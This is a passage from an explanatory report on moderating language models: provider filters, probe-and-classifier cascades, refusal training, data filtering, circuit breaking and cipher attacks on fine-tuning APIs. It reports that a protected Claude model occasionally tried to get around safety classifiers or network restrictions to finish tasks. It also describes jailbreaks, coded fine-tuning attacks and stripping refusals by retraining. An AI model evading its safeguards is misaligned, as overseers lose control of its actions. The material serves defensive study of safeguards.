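| Google's Gemini API | The blocking threshold for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content | A block reason for a request, or a safety finish reason for an answer, with a rating for each category |
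| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | The severity at which it blocked hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm; switching a filter off needed Microsoft's approval | An error for a request, or a content-filter finish reason for an answer |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | The strength of each filter, plus forbidden topics and words | A stop reason showing that a guardrail intervened, and an optional record of the rule involved |
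| Anthropic's API | Nothing in the built-in classifiers | "Refusal" as the stop reason |

The Gemini API's thresholds applied to the probability that content was harmful, while Azure's applied to its severity. An obvious but mild insult could rate high on Gemini's scale and low on Azure's, so a customer moving between the platforms can't simply copy the settings.

A pause in the middle of an OpenAI model's answer is a less definite signal, because it may only mean that classifiers are reviewing the text.

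A provider's block can be based on information that no outside filter has. Google runs probes on Gemini's hidden states, so a Gemini block may depend partly on the probes' results. But the customer receives at most a category and a coarse rating, not the probe's score. Providers also rarely disclose which classifier caused a refusal, or how often their built-in classifiers make errors on traffic like the customer's.

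Customers can still log these signals and review accounts that trigger them repeatedly. Text that isn't blocked has only passed the provider's rules, so a children's education service would need its own check for swearing or dating advice.

### Asking the protected model to judge its own answer

A separate model can interpret a text differently from the model it protects. This limits moderation by any separate model, whether it uses that model's hidden states or its written verdict. In the confidence results, for example, AutoDAN's jailbreaks made Llama 2 less confident and Vicuna more confident. Guard benchmarks don't measure this difference because their labels describe the text, not its effect on a particular model.

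Asking the protected model to check its own answer removes part of the gap. Chen and colleagues mention defences that append the question "Is it harmful?" to the response. The customer can ask in two ways:

- **In the same conversation.** A model's hidden states for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the provider runs the same model on the same text, it recomputes essentially the same hidden states for the request and the answer, and the verdict can draw on them. Any jailbreak in the request is still there too, and can influence the verdict.
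- **In a new conversation that contains only the answer.** This leaves out the attacker's instructions, but also the context. If the answer is in code words that the request defined, the judge may not understand it.

In either case, the customer sees a verdict but not the hidden states behind it. The model has also learned both when to refuse and what to call harmful, so it may approve an answer for the same reason it wrote it. Its verdicts can also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model let through 70% of attacks when the prompt had no graded examples, but recognised most of them when it did. They tested grades for requests, so their figures don't show how well a model would judge its own answers.

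The check also requires another call. For a 200-token request and a 600-token answer, the judge reads about 800 tokens plus the question, although prompt caching can make this cheaper. A model that always reasons will also reason about the verdict, and the customer must hold back the answer until the verdict arrives. The provider's filter may also block the judging call, as happened in BELLS-O.

Moderating with the protected model itself makes most sense when a weaker model might not understand the text, as with ciphers or less common languages. If the greater risk is that an argument has persuaded the protected model, a different model is a better judge, since the same argument may not work on both.

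## Combining a cheap check on everything with a costly check on a few

A probe takes almost no compute to run, but the best text classifiers catch more attacks and need much more compute. The classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025 added 23% to the compute needed to serve its model, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A cascade combines the two kinds of check by running a lightweight one on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on the items that the first escalates. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones used a cascade to find objects in images, with simple tests that ruled out most of an image before more demanding tests ran.

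### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking one item is

C = c1 + r × c2,

where c1 is the cost of a first-stage check, c2 is the cost of a second-stage check, and r is the share of items that the first stage escalates.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers to protect Claude Opus 4. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. If a second-stage check takes 1 unit of compute, checking an exchange takes an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that because it runs on every exchange.

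Escalating fewer exchanges would save little compute, since the first stage alone uses 0.33 units. Using a probe as the first stage saves far more. Its c1 is close to zero, so escalating 5.5% of traffic uses about 0.055 units in total, roughly an eighth of what the two text classifiers use.

If c1 and c2 are times, the formula also gives the average delay, but users' actual delays can differ widely. If the first stage takes 50 milliseconds, the second takes 1,000, and r is 5%, the average delay is 100 milliseconds, but 19 in 20 users wait 50 milliseconds and the rest wait 1,050.

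### What the first stage lets through

The second stage never checks an attack that the first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 80% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. A better second stage could raise this to 80% at most.

Operators set the first threshold low because a false alarm at that stage leads to one extra check, not a refusal. The best probe McKenzie and colleagues tested was weak at a false-positive rate of 1% but did much better at 20% to 40%. Those rates would be unacceptable for blocking but are acceptable for a first stage. Cunningham and colleagues set their first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-team collections.

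In the table's example, first-stage scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3.5 for attacks. The second stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives.

| Harmless requests escalated | Attacks escalated | Attacks the cascade catches | Second-stage checks per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 88% | 84% | 10,000 |
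| 5% | 97% | 92% | 50,000 |
| 10% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 100,000 |
| 30% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 300,000 |

The first stage alone, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would catch 66% of attacks. Escalating 10% of requests to the second stage raises detection to 93.7%. Tripling the number of second-stage checks after that adds about one percentage point.

If the second stage makes the final decision, a cascade can't raise more false alarms than the second stage would on its own. How many fewer it raises depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose the second stage would wrongly flag 1,000 harmless requests in a million, and the first stage escalates 10% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, only about 100 of the 1,000 reach the second stage. If both stages react to the same alarming words, nearly all 1,000 reach it.

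The escalation rate r also needs monitoring after the protected model is updated. In the Mistral-7B update described earlier, a probe's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% at a fixed threshold. In a cascade, users would see few extra refusals, but the second stage would have about 15 times as much to check. If scores shifted down instead, the operator would spend less on checking but more attacks would get through, so a sudden drop in r can be a worse sign than a rise.

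### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first text classifier with a probe. The system they describe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as follows:

1. While the model writes, a probe on its hidden states scores the exchange.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, no other check runs.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.
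4. The system combines the two logits: final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
5. If the final score is too high, the system refuses.

Suppose the probe's logit is 2, the classifier's is −1, and the system refuses when the final score is 0 or above. The final score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.65, so the system refuses, although the classifier's logit alone would not have triggered a refusal. If the classifier's logit were −3, the final score would be −0.25 and the answer would continue. The classifier can therefore prevent a refusal when the probe's logit is positive, but only if its own logit is negative enough.

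Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues ranked about 7,000 attempts to get weapons-related answers by each classifier's score. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the rankings from two text classifiers did.

All three classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The text classifiers receive only the words of the exchange and interpret them with their own, smaller models, while the probe receives the protected model's hidden states, which reflect that model's interpretation. The comparison of rankings supports the claim that the signals differ, but it doesn't identify what the probe detects that the text classifiers miss.

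When two classifiers make different errors, averaging their scores lets a high score from one make up for a low score from the other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier missed far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly and used more compute. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks it used for the comparison, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well, so the result doesn't depend on the tuned weights.

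Cunningham and colleagues found that, on this collection, a cascade could beat the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of the compute. To save that much, it would have to escalate only about 1% of exchanges. The probe escalated 5.5% of real traffic, and at that rate the cascade uses about 18 times less compute than running the classifier on everything.

### Compute, refusals and red-teaming

The table compares three of Anthropic's systems, with compute shown relative to the earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is, as before, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions.

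| | Separate input and output classifiers | Two text classifiers in a cascade | Probe, then Haiku classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Relative compute | 100 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

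The drop from 27.8 to 3.5 is about eightfold, as the formula predicts. Less of the two-classifier cascade's saving comes from its design. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier single exchange classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone. The cascade design therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives when the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of what it checks.

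The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment that Anthropic ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The rate includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate on this traffic can't be much above 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. In the table, though, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% with the earlier classifiers to 0.050%, and the two-classifier cascade refused less than either.

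Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. One vulnerability is too few to establish that this system is more robust than the others. If queries were equally likely to succeed against the earlier pair and the final system, the final system would have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

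Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the three systems protected different models. A newer model may refuse more harmful requests without any classifier, which would make its classifiers look more effective. The team also changed the questions and the payment rules when it tested the two-classifier cascade.

A bounty program's vulnerability count can also understate what a determined attacker could do. No tester in the program found an attack on the two-classifier cascade that got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

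### Google's cascade with two thresholds

In Anthropic's production system, the probe never refuses an exchange by itself. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cascade in which it can. The probe has two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request at once.
- If the score is between the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

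This saves calls on blatant attacks, but nothing corrects the probe's high-confidence false alarms. The simplest thresholds are equally far above and below the score at which the probe alone would flag a request. Choosing them separately works better because Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic more heavily than missed attacks in their error measure.

A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending more than the best share to Flash raised the error, because the probe's most confident verdicts were more reliable than Flash's verdicts on the same requests.

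Most of the error bars overlap, so the data don't establish that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. The cost saving is much clearer. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade which beat Flash cost about a fiftieth as much.

A deferral rate of 8% and a cost of one fiftieth don't fit the cost formula, which gives about a twelfth at that rate. The formula assumes that every request costs the same to check, but Flash costs more to run on longer prompts, so a cascade that mostly defers short requests would cost less than the formula predicts. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures may also come from different threshold settings.

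Flash performed better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage at every level of spending, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

The cascade can still miss attacks rewritten as stories. The probe alone missed many of them, and Flash can catch only those that the probe scores above the lower threshold.

McKenzie and colleagues used a different routing rule. They sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a larger model and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of compute, this did better than either method alone, even when the second model was a fine-tuned classifier with 1 billion parameters that was less accurate than the probe. But the rule depends on the mix of conversations in the test data. Half of theirs were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations.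 On a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is harmless, and the rule would send the larger model ordinary conversations instead of those near the boundary.

### A cascade built only from text

An API customer can't use a probe on a closed model as the first stage, but can put a small text classifier in front of a larger guard. Chen built COGNIT-Guard, a cascade of this kind, and tested it mainly on Chinese-language questions about law and compliance.

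The first stage runs on an ordinary processor. It searches the text for fixed patterns and weights each word by how often it appears in the text and how rare it is elsewhere. It then compares the text with stored examples and passes the results to a set of decision trees, which return a probability p that the request is a violation. The system's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. With a confidence threshold of 0.70, the first stage decides alone when p is at least 0.70 or at most 0.30, and sends the rest to the second stage. The second stage is a model with 322 million parameters that runs on a Huawei accelerator chip and returns a probability in a single pass.

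In a live test on 130 items, the first stage settled 123 and escalated seven. The delays were:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| First stage | 38.91 ms |
| Sending the request to the accelerator | 28.80 ms |
| Second stage | 21.77 ms |
| Total for an escalated request | 89.48 ms |
| Average over all 130 requests | 41.63 ms |

The cascade's average delay is almost twice the 21.77 milliseconds that the larger model takes alone, but that figure leaves out the time a request may need to travel to the accelerator. With travel time included, the larger model would take about 51 milliseconds and the cascade would be about 9 milliseconds faster. In either case, the cascade mainly saves accelerator time, because its first stage, though slow, handles about 95% of requests without the accelerator.

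Chen also varied the threshold in an offline test on 635 items. The first stage's features were already computed, which cut that stage's time to 10.5 milliseconds. The published averages leave out the first stage's time for escalated requests, so the last column adds it back, using C = c1 + r × c2.

| Confidence threshold | Escalated | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Published average delay | Delay by the formula |
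|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 100% | 98.90% | 0.42% | 21.8 ms | 21.8 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.58% | 0.00% | 17.4 ms | 23.8 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.58% | 0.00% | 14.3 ms | 17.8 ms |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.32% | 2.52% | 11.5 ms | 12.3 ms |
| First stage alone | 0% | 97.17% | 2.52% | 10.5 ms | 10.5 ms |

At a threshold of 0.90, the cascade is slower than the larger model alone because most requests go through both stages. A threshold of 0.80 looks like the best compromise on this test, with no false alarms and a third of requests sent to the larger model.

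The live system used a threshold of 0.70. It classified 129 of 130 items correctly (99.23%) with no false positives, but only 48 of the items were harmless, so its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 7.4%. At the same threshold, the offline test had a false-positive rate of 2.52% with nearly five times as many items, so operators should give that figure more weight.

The weak result at 0.70 may be partly because the first stage's probabilities are unreliable. Chen reports an expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, of 13.11% for the first stage and 1.12% for the larger model. If the first stage is overconfident, a cascade that routes by confidence will accept many of its wrong answers instead of passing them on.

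COGNIT-Guard is not usable outside its own subject. On 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, the first stage was right 53.3% of the time and the larger model 65.1%, even after the larger model was retrained with general examples. A filter that called every question safe would have scored 67.0%, since 1,406 of them were safe.

A customer with broader traffic would need different components, and the BELLS-O results suggest how to choose them. On clear requests, Qwen3Guard caught more of the harmful ones than GPT-5.2 did and raised no false alarms. Having GPT-5.2 review Qwen3Guard's flags on these requests would therefore let through some harmful requests that Qwen3Guard had caught, without removing any false alarms.

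For disguised requests, however, Lakera Guard flagged too many harmless look-alikes to be a good choice for blocking, but it would be more useful as a first stage in front of GPT-5.2. It caught 95.3% of the disguised attacks and GPT-5.2 caught 90.5%, so a system that blocked only what both flagged would catch between 86% and 90.5%. That system would flag at most 15.9% of the look-alikes, GPT-5.2's own rate. It would be no more accurate than GPT-5.2 alone, but much cheaper. Lakera Guard flagged about 20% of plain harmless requests, so GPT-5.2 would check roughly a fifth of ordinary traffic. This would cost about $0.10 per 1,000 incoming requests plus the price of the detector, instead of $0.49.

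The customer can't get the advantage Anthropic gets from averaging a probe with a text classifier, because both of the customer's stages work from the same text. Their errors probably overlap less if the two stages use models from different developers, trained on different data.

### The layers that providers disclose

OpenAI has described a cascade for biological misuse whose first stage, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, is a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Only biology-related content goes to a second check, which takes more compute. A small model can catch nearly all biology content because a topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose. But every biology student's question also goes to the second stage, so r can't fall below the share of traffic that concerns biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for attempts to get harmful answers,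 so most ordinary science questions needn't go further, though its probe still flagged more of them than the text classifiers did.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had strengthened GPT-6 Astra's safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. It had also added protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised. Only a group of testers would initially get access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

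Kramár and colleagues say their research informed the misuse probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini, but their results for the cascade with Flash come from test sets, not live traffic.

Anthropic reduces the harm of false alarms by changing what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes classifiers that trigger on topics related to four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, accelerating frontier AI development, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When the cybersecurity classifiers trigger, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, so the user still gets help. These classifiers run in addition to the ones that block harmful chemical and biological requests on all of Anthropic's recent frontier models. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable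 5, runs without the relevant safeguards for a small number of vetted partners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists the protections against chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers check conversations in real time, and access controls govern who is exempt from them. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty program, gathers threat intelligence, keeps options for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, and guards against theft of the model's weights.

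Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that users can ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code, which developers do to secure their own software. They still can't ask it to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be looking. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes a two-stage system in which a probe screens all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. This account is second-hand, but it matches the design that Cunningham and colleagues published in January.

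The Opus 5 card also reports that, while monitoring internal use, Anthropic found the protected model itself occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task. These attempts, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

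## Moderation when users hold or can retrain the weights

A provider can enforce its checks on a closed model because every request passes through its servers. A downloaded model runs on whatever hardware its user chooses, so self-hosters can use every method described so far, including probes, but no provider can make them use any. A guard model is a separate program, so they can leave it out without having to defeat it.

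The French company Mistral opened its largest model, Mistral Large 4, to customers through an API on October 6, 2026, and, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, published the weights on October 29. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) that Mistral warned users that the guardrails on its API do not automatically carry over to copies hosted by others, so teams running the model themselves have to supply their own.

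### Who decides whether to moderate

A company that builds a product on an open model can moderate it as a closed provider would. Its users see only text, so it can run a guard, a probe or a cascade that they cannot remove. It also has reason to, since harmful answers can drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

Developers can advise such companies but can't supervise them. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a 30-billion-parameter agent model that Meta released in August 2026, strongly recommends deploying the model inside a larger system with additional guardrails, such as asking a person to confirm any action that can't be undone. It tells those building on the model to run their own safety tests, and makes them responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if people under 18 may use the product. The card's figures support the advice, since 28.4% of the attacks on Muse Glimmer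 succeeded on Siren AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents.

A hosting platform runs open models on its own machines and sells access to them. It can read the text and the hidden states, so it could moderate as thoroughly as a closed provider, but the added cost gives it a reason not to. DeepInfra's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists a price of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so 1,000 exchanges with 200-token requests and 600-token answers cost $0.78. Checking those requests one at a time with Qwen3Guard, at the 13 cents per 1,000 measured in BELLS-O, would add about 17%. Large batches would cut that to about 0.5% but delay each request by several seconds. A customer who dislikes a platform's filter can also take the same model to another host.

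Few outside rules push platforms to moderate. The Apache 2.0 licence on Muse Glimmer does not require anyone to do so. News.at reports that Mistral's licence for Large 4 allows further training and commercial use, but offering the model to others as a service requires a separate commercial licence. Mistral could use that contract to require moderation, although the clause looks designed mainly to protect its own API business.

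The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Providers of freely licensed models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model has "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used a very large amount of compute. News.at could not tell from Mistral's documents how Large 4 is classified. These duties apply to the company that supplies the model, so they don't determine what a platform renting it out must check.

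When a person runs a model privately, no one else sees the conversation. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer's language model to under 20 GB, so it runs offline on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A linear probe on all 52 of its layers would have about 346,000 weights and take up less than a megabyte. A private user could therefore add moderation with almost no extra memory or computation. Some have reason to, such as a parent setting up a homework assistant, but a user who wants harmful answers does not.

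Hardware limits who can run the largest models themselves. All the examples in Large 4's model card use eight graphics processors, according to News.at. That rules out a home computer, but a small organisation could rent the machines.

### How long refusal training lasts

Developers can't enforce a filter on a downloaded model, so they have to build any protection into the weights before release, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on examples of safe behaviour, including when to ask permission before using a tool. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalises others, to discourage policy violations without discouraging help with legitimate requests. Meta also used synthetic data to train the model to share only the personal information a task needs.

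Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate among open models. News.at describes this as the refusal rate for malicious cyberattack requests, while *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* describes it as an average over three public tests of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). In either case, Mistral measured its own model as released. A refusal rate is a good guide to how the model will treat ordinary users who leave it unchanged, but not to how it will behave after someone retrains it.

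Refusals do not survive much retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attempts to make safeguards resistant to retraining and found that several hundred training steps, or fewer, were consistently enough to undo them. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a model from scratch takes a great many of them. The likely reason is that refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in the paper, described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

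Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as a company's own documents, can also accidentally weaken or remove its safeguards. A company that adapts an open model should therefore repeat the safety tests on the adapted version rather than rely on the developer's figures.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't reveal facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether removing texts on biology relevant to biological weapons from the training data would protect a model for longer than further training afterwards.

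Their filter is a cascade that runs on documents instead of conversations:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two. This passed 91.58% of the main training set at very little cost.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and judged whether each really concerned the subject or was ordinary biology.

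Both stages together took about a day and a half on 80 H100 cards, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute for training the model. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, including one on unfiltered data. The "strong filter" model skipped the classifier, so the team discarded every document that the keyword search had caught, which was 8.42% of the main set and 9.36% of a smaller set used in the final phase of training. The "weak filter" model used the classifier in the final phase only, which reduced the share discarded in that phase to 4.96%.

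To measure what the models knew, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, against 25% for guessing, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to score each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

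On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension matched those of the unfiltered model. The team then tried to teach them the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not give them the knowledge either.

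Several things limit the result:

- **Effort.** Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06% of the text used in the original training, so the study doesn't show how the models would hold up against a well-funded group.
- **Size.** The team trained the models only until they reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio set. Muse Glimmer scores 86.5% and Kimi K3, a larger open model, 89.1%. A model that knows and reasons this much more may be able to work out some of the missing facts from those that remain.
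- **Supplied text.** When the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could find easily searchable material without the model too, so the added danger may be small.
- **Type of harm.** Filtering suits harms that depend on rare, specialised knowledge. It would do little against scams or harassment, which need only ordinary language. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Mistral promotes Large 4 for defence.

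The team also tried replacing the missing texts with false ones, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hoping the models would learn wrong facts. This gave no clear improvement and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The team suspects that even false texts taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

Other developers have said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. A filtered model can still use dangerous text supplied to it, and a closed provider could even take advantage of this by training a model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a database of that material only for customers it has vetted.

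### Training a model to resist modification

Circuit breaking, the main alternative that O'Brien and colleagues tested, changes a finished model's hidden states. A developer trains small sets of added weights at several layers to keep the hidden states the same on harmless text and to make them orthogonal to the original ones on harmful text, meaning that the dot product of the old and new vectors is zero.

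Suppose a harmful request produced the hidden state (3, 1) before circuit breaking and produces (−1, 3) afterward. The dot product of the two states is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. A probe with the weights (3, 1) and no constant would have scored the old state at 10 and would score the new one at 0, so a self-hoster who applies circuit breaking would have to refit any existing probe. The later layers also no longer receive the information they need to continue a harmful answer, so the answer becomes incoherent.

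Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, and it prevented models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt. But further training on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology quickly made it ineffective. Models with both protections resisted the widest range of attacks, but no model withstood further training combined with a dangerous passage in the prompt.

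### Guard models, licences and holding back

A developer can publish a guard model for self-hosters to run beside the main one. Meta offers *Llama Guard 4 12B* as a separate download. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard almost three months after its gpt-oss models, while Mistral published Shieldstral before Large 4. Running Shieldstral adds little to the hardware that Large 4 requires, but a guard's memory use matters more on a home computer. At two bytes per parameter, a guard with 3 billion parameters takes 6 GB, which would leave almost nothing free on a 24 GB card already holding Muse Glimmer.

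The list of files released for Muse Glimmer includes the weights, compressed versions, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up text generation, but no guard. Meta says it tested the model with safeguards that filter prompts and answers, so a company that downloads only the listed files doesn't get the whole system Meta tested.

Further training of the main model doesn't wear away a guard's protection, which lasts exactly as long as the self-hoster keeps the guard running.

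Licence terms last in a similar way, as long as someone can find the violator and is willing to sue. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) contrasts the model's permissive licence with the custom licence Meta used for its earlier Llama models. A custom licence can forbid particular uses, which matters to large companies but does little to restrain anonymous users.

The developer can also withhold the weights, or withhold only the most capable version. Mistral planned to let security experts and government authorities test a less restricted Large 4 before the public release, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*. Selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised variant. Withholding the weights prevents outsiders from retraining the model unless someone steals them.

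### Testing the worst case before release

Outsiders can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a developer has to test the model without refusals to learn what a release could lead to. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the test malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology related to creating threats and at hacking exercises, then compared it with open and closed models.

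The result fell short of OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High", the level in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities available from open models, but on most of the biology tests at least one other open model already scored as well or nearly as well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field.

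This is better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate, because it measures what the model can still do once its refusals are gone. However, OpenAI tested its own model and had a commercial interest in the result. The test also measured only what training methods could achieve in 2025, while people can keep improving a published model for years with newer methods and better tools.

Meta's assessment of Muse Glimmer is less thorough. The model scored below Kimi K3 on all six knowledge tests Meta ran for chemical and biological risk, and Meta rated that risk "moderate or lower". Meta inferred the same rating for cyber and loss-of-control risks from that of Muse Spark, a stronger model, without assessing them separately. This inference is reasonable for the model as released, but the card reports no test of what the model could do after being deliberately trained for misuse.

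### Fine-tuning through an API

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads example requests and answers, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API. The customer can change the model's behaviour, possibly including its refusals, without holding the weights. The provider can still read every request, answer and hidden state, and can shut the copy down.

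Providers usually run a classifier on the uploaded fine-tuning examples and reject sets with too much harmful content. This check fails if a customer encodes the content so that each example looks harmless. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), by researchers at Constellation and Anthropic and one independent researcher, tests whether monitoring the fine-tuned model while customers use it can catch what the check misses.

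The team fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that stood in for a closed one. Some copies learned harmless tasks, such as general conversation or protein science. Others learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The linear probe scores the last token's hidden state at layer 32. The team trained it on hidden states from four harmless and four harmful copies together, so that it had to rely on a signal they shared.

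They compared the probe with three other monitors: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a Claude Sonnet model from 2024, and the fine-tuned copy itself. The last two were prompted to judge requests and warned to look for coded messages. The table averages seven tests on harmless copies and seven on copies that had learned a code. Three of those codes were new to the probe.

| Monitor | Accuracy, harmless copies | Accuracy, coded harmful requests | Accuracy on its worst code |
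|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| Fine-tuned copy as its own judge | 97.7% | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 96.8% | 89.5% | 45.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 74.8% | Under 0.1% | 0% |

The team's claim of over 99% accuracy holds on average but not for every code. The probe reached 96.8% on one code, and both prompted models did better on it. The probe's advantages are that it did not fail badly on any code and is much cheaper to run.

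If the fine-tuned copy is used as its own judge, a malicious customer could train it to approve harmful requests, because the customer chose its training data. The provider keeps the probe's weights, but the probe's inputs are hidden states from a model that the customer has changed.

Those changes need not ruin a probe. Duan found that fine-tuning damaged frozen probes in about half of the tests, but each of those probes had been trained on a single version of its model. Training on several fine-tuned copies and on varied examples probably explains much of the better result here. A probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting harm in new codes, and adding a single family of codes to its training improved it sharply. The signal was also spread widely through the hidden states. The team could remove the direction a probe used, fit a new probe to what was left, and repeat this about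 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy.

All the coded requests in the test set were harmful, so a probe that flagged any coded text would have scored just as well on them. The study therefore could not measure false alarms that honest customers might trigger, for example by fine-tuning a model on an unusual notation. It also did not test customers who adapt to the monitor, and some later attacks might use hiding methods that are new to the probe.

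One proposal is for a provider to set two thresholds, rejecting requests above the higher one and sending those in between for review. Even at 99.9% accuracy on harmless requests, automatic rejection would wrongly block about 1,000 in every million, so review seems the safer default for most flags.

### The argument over release

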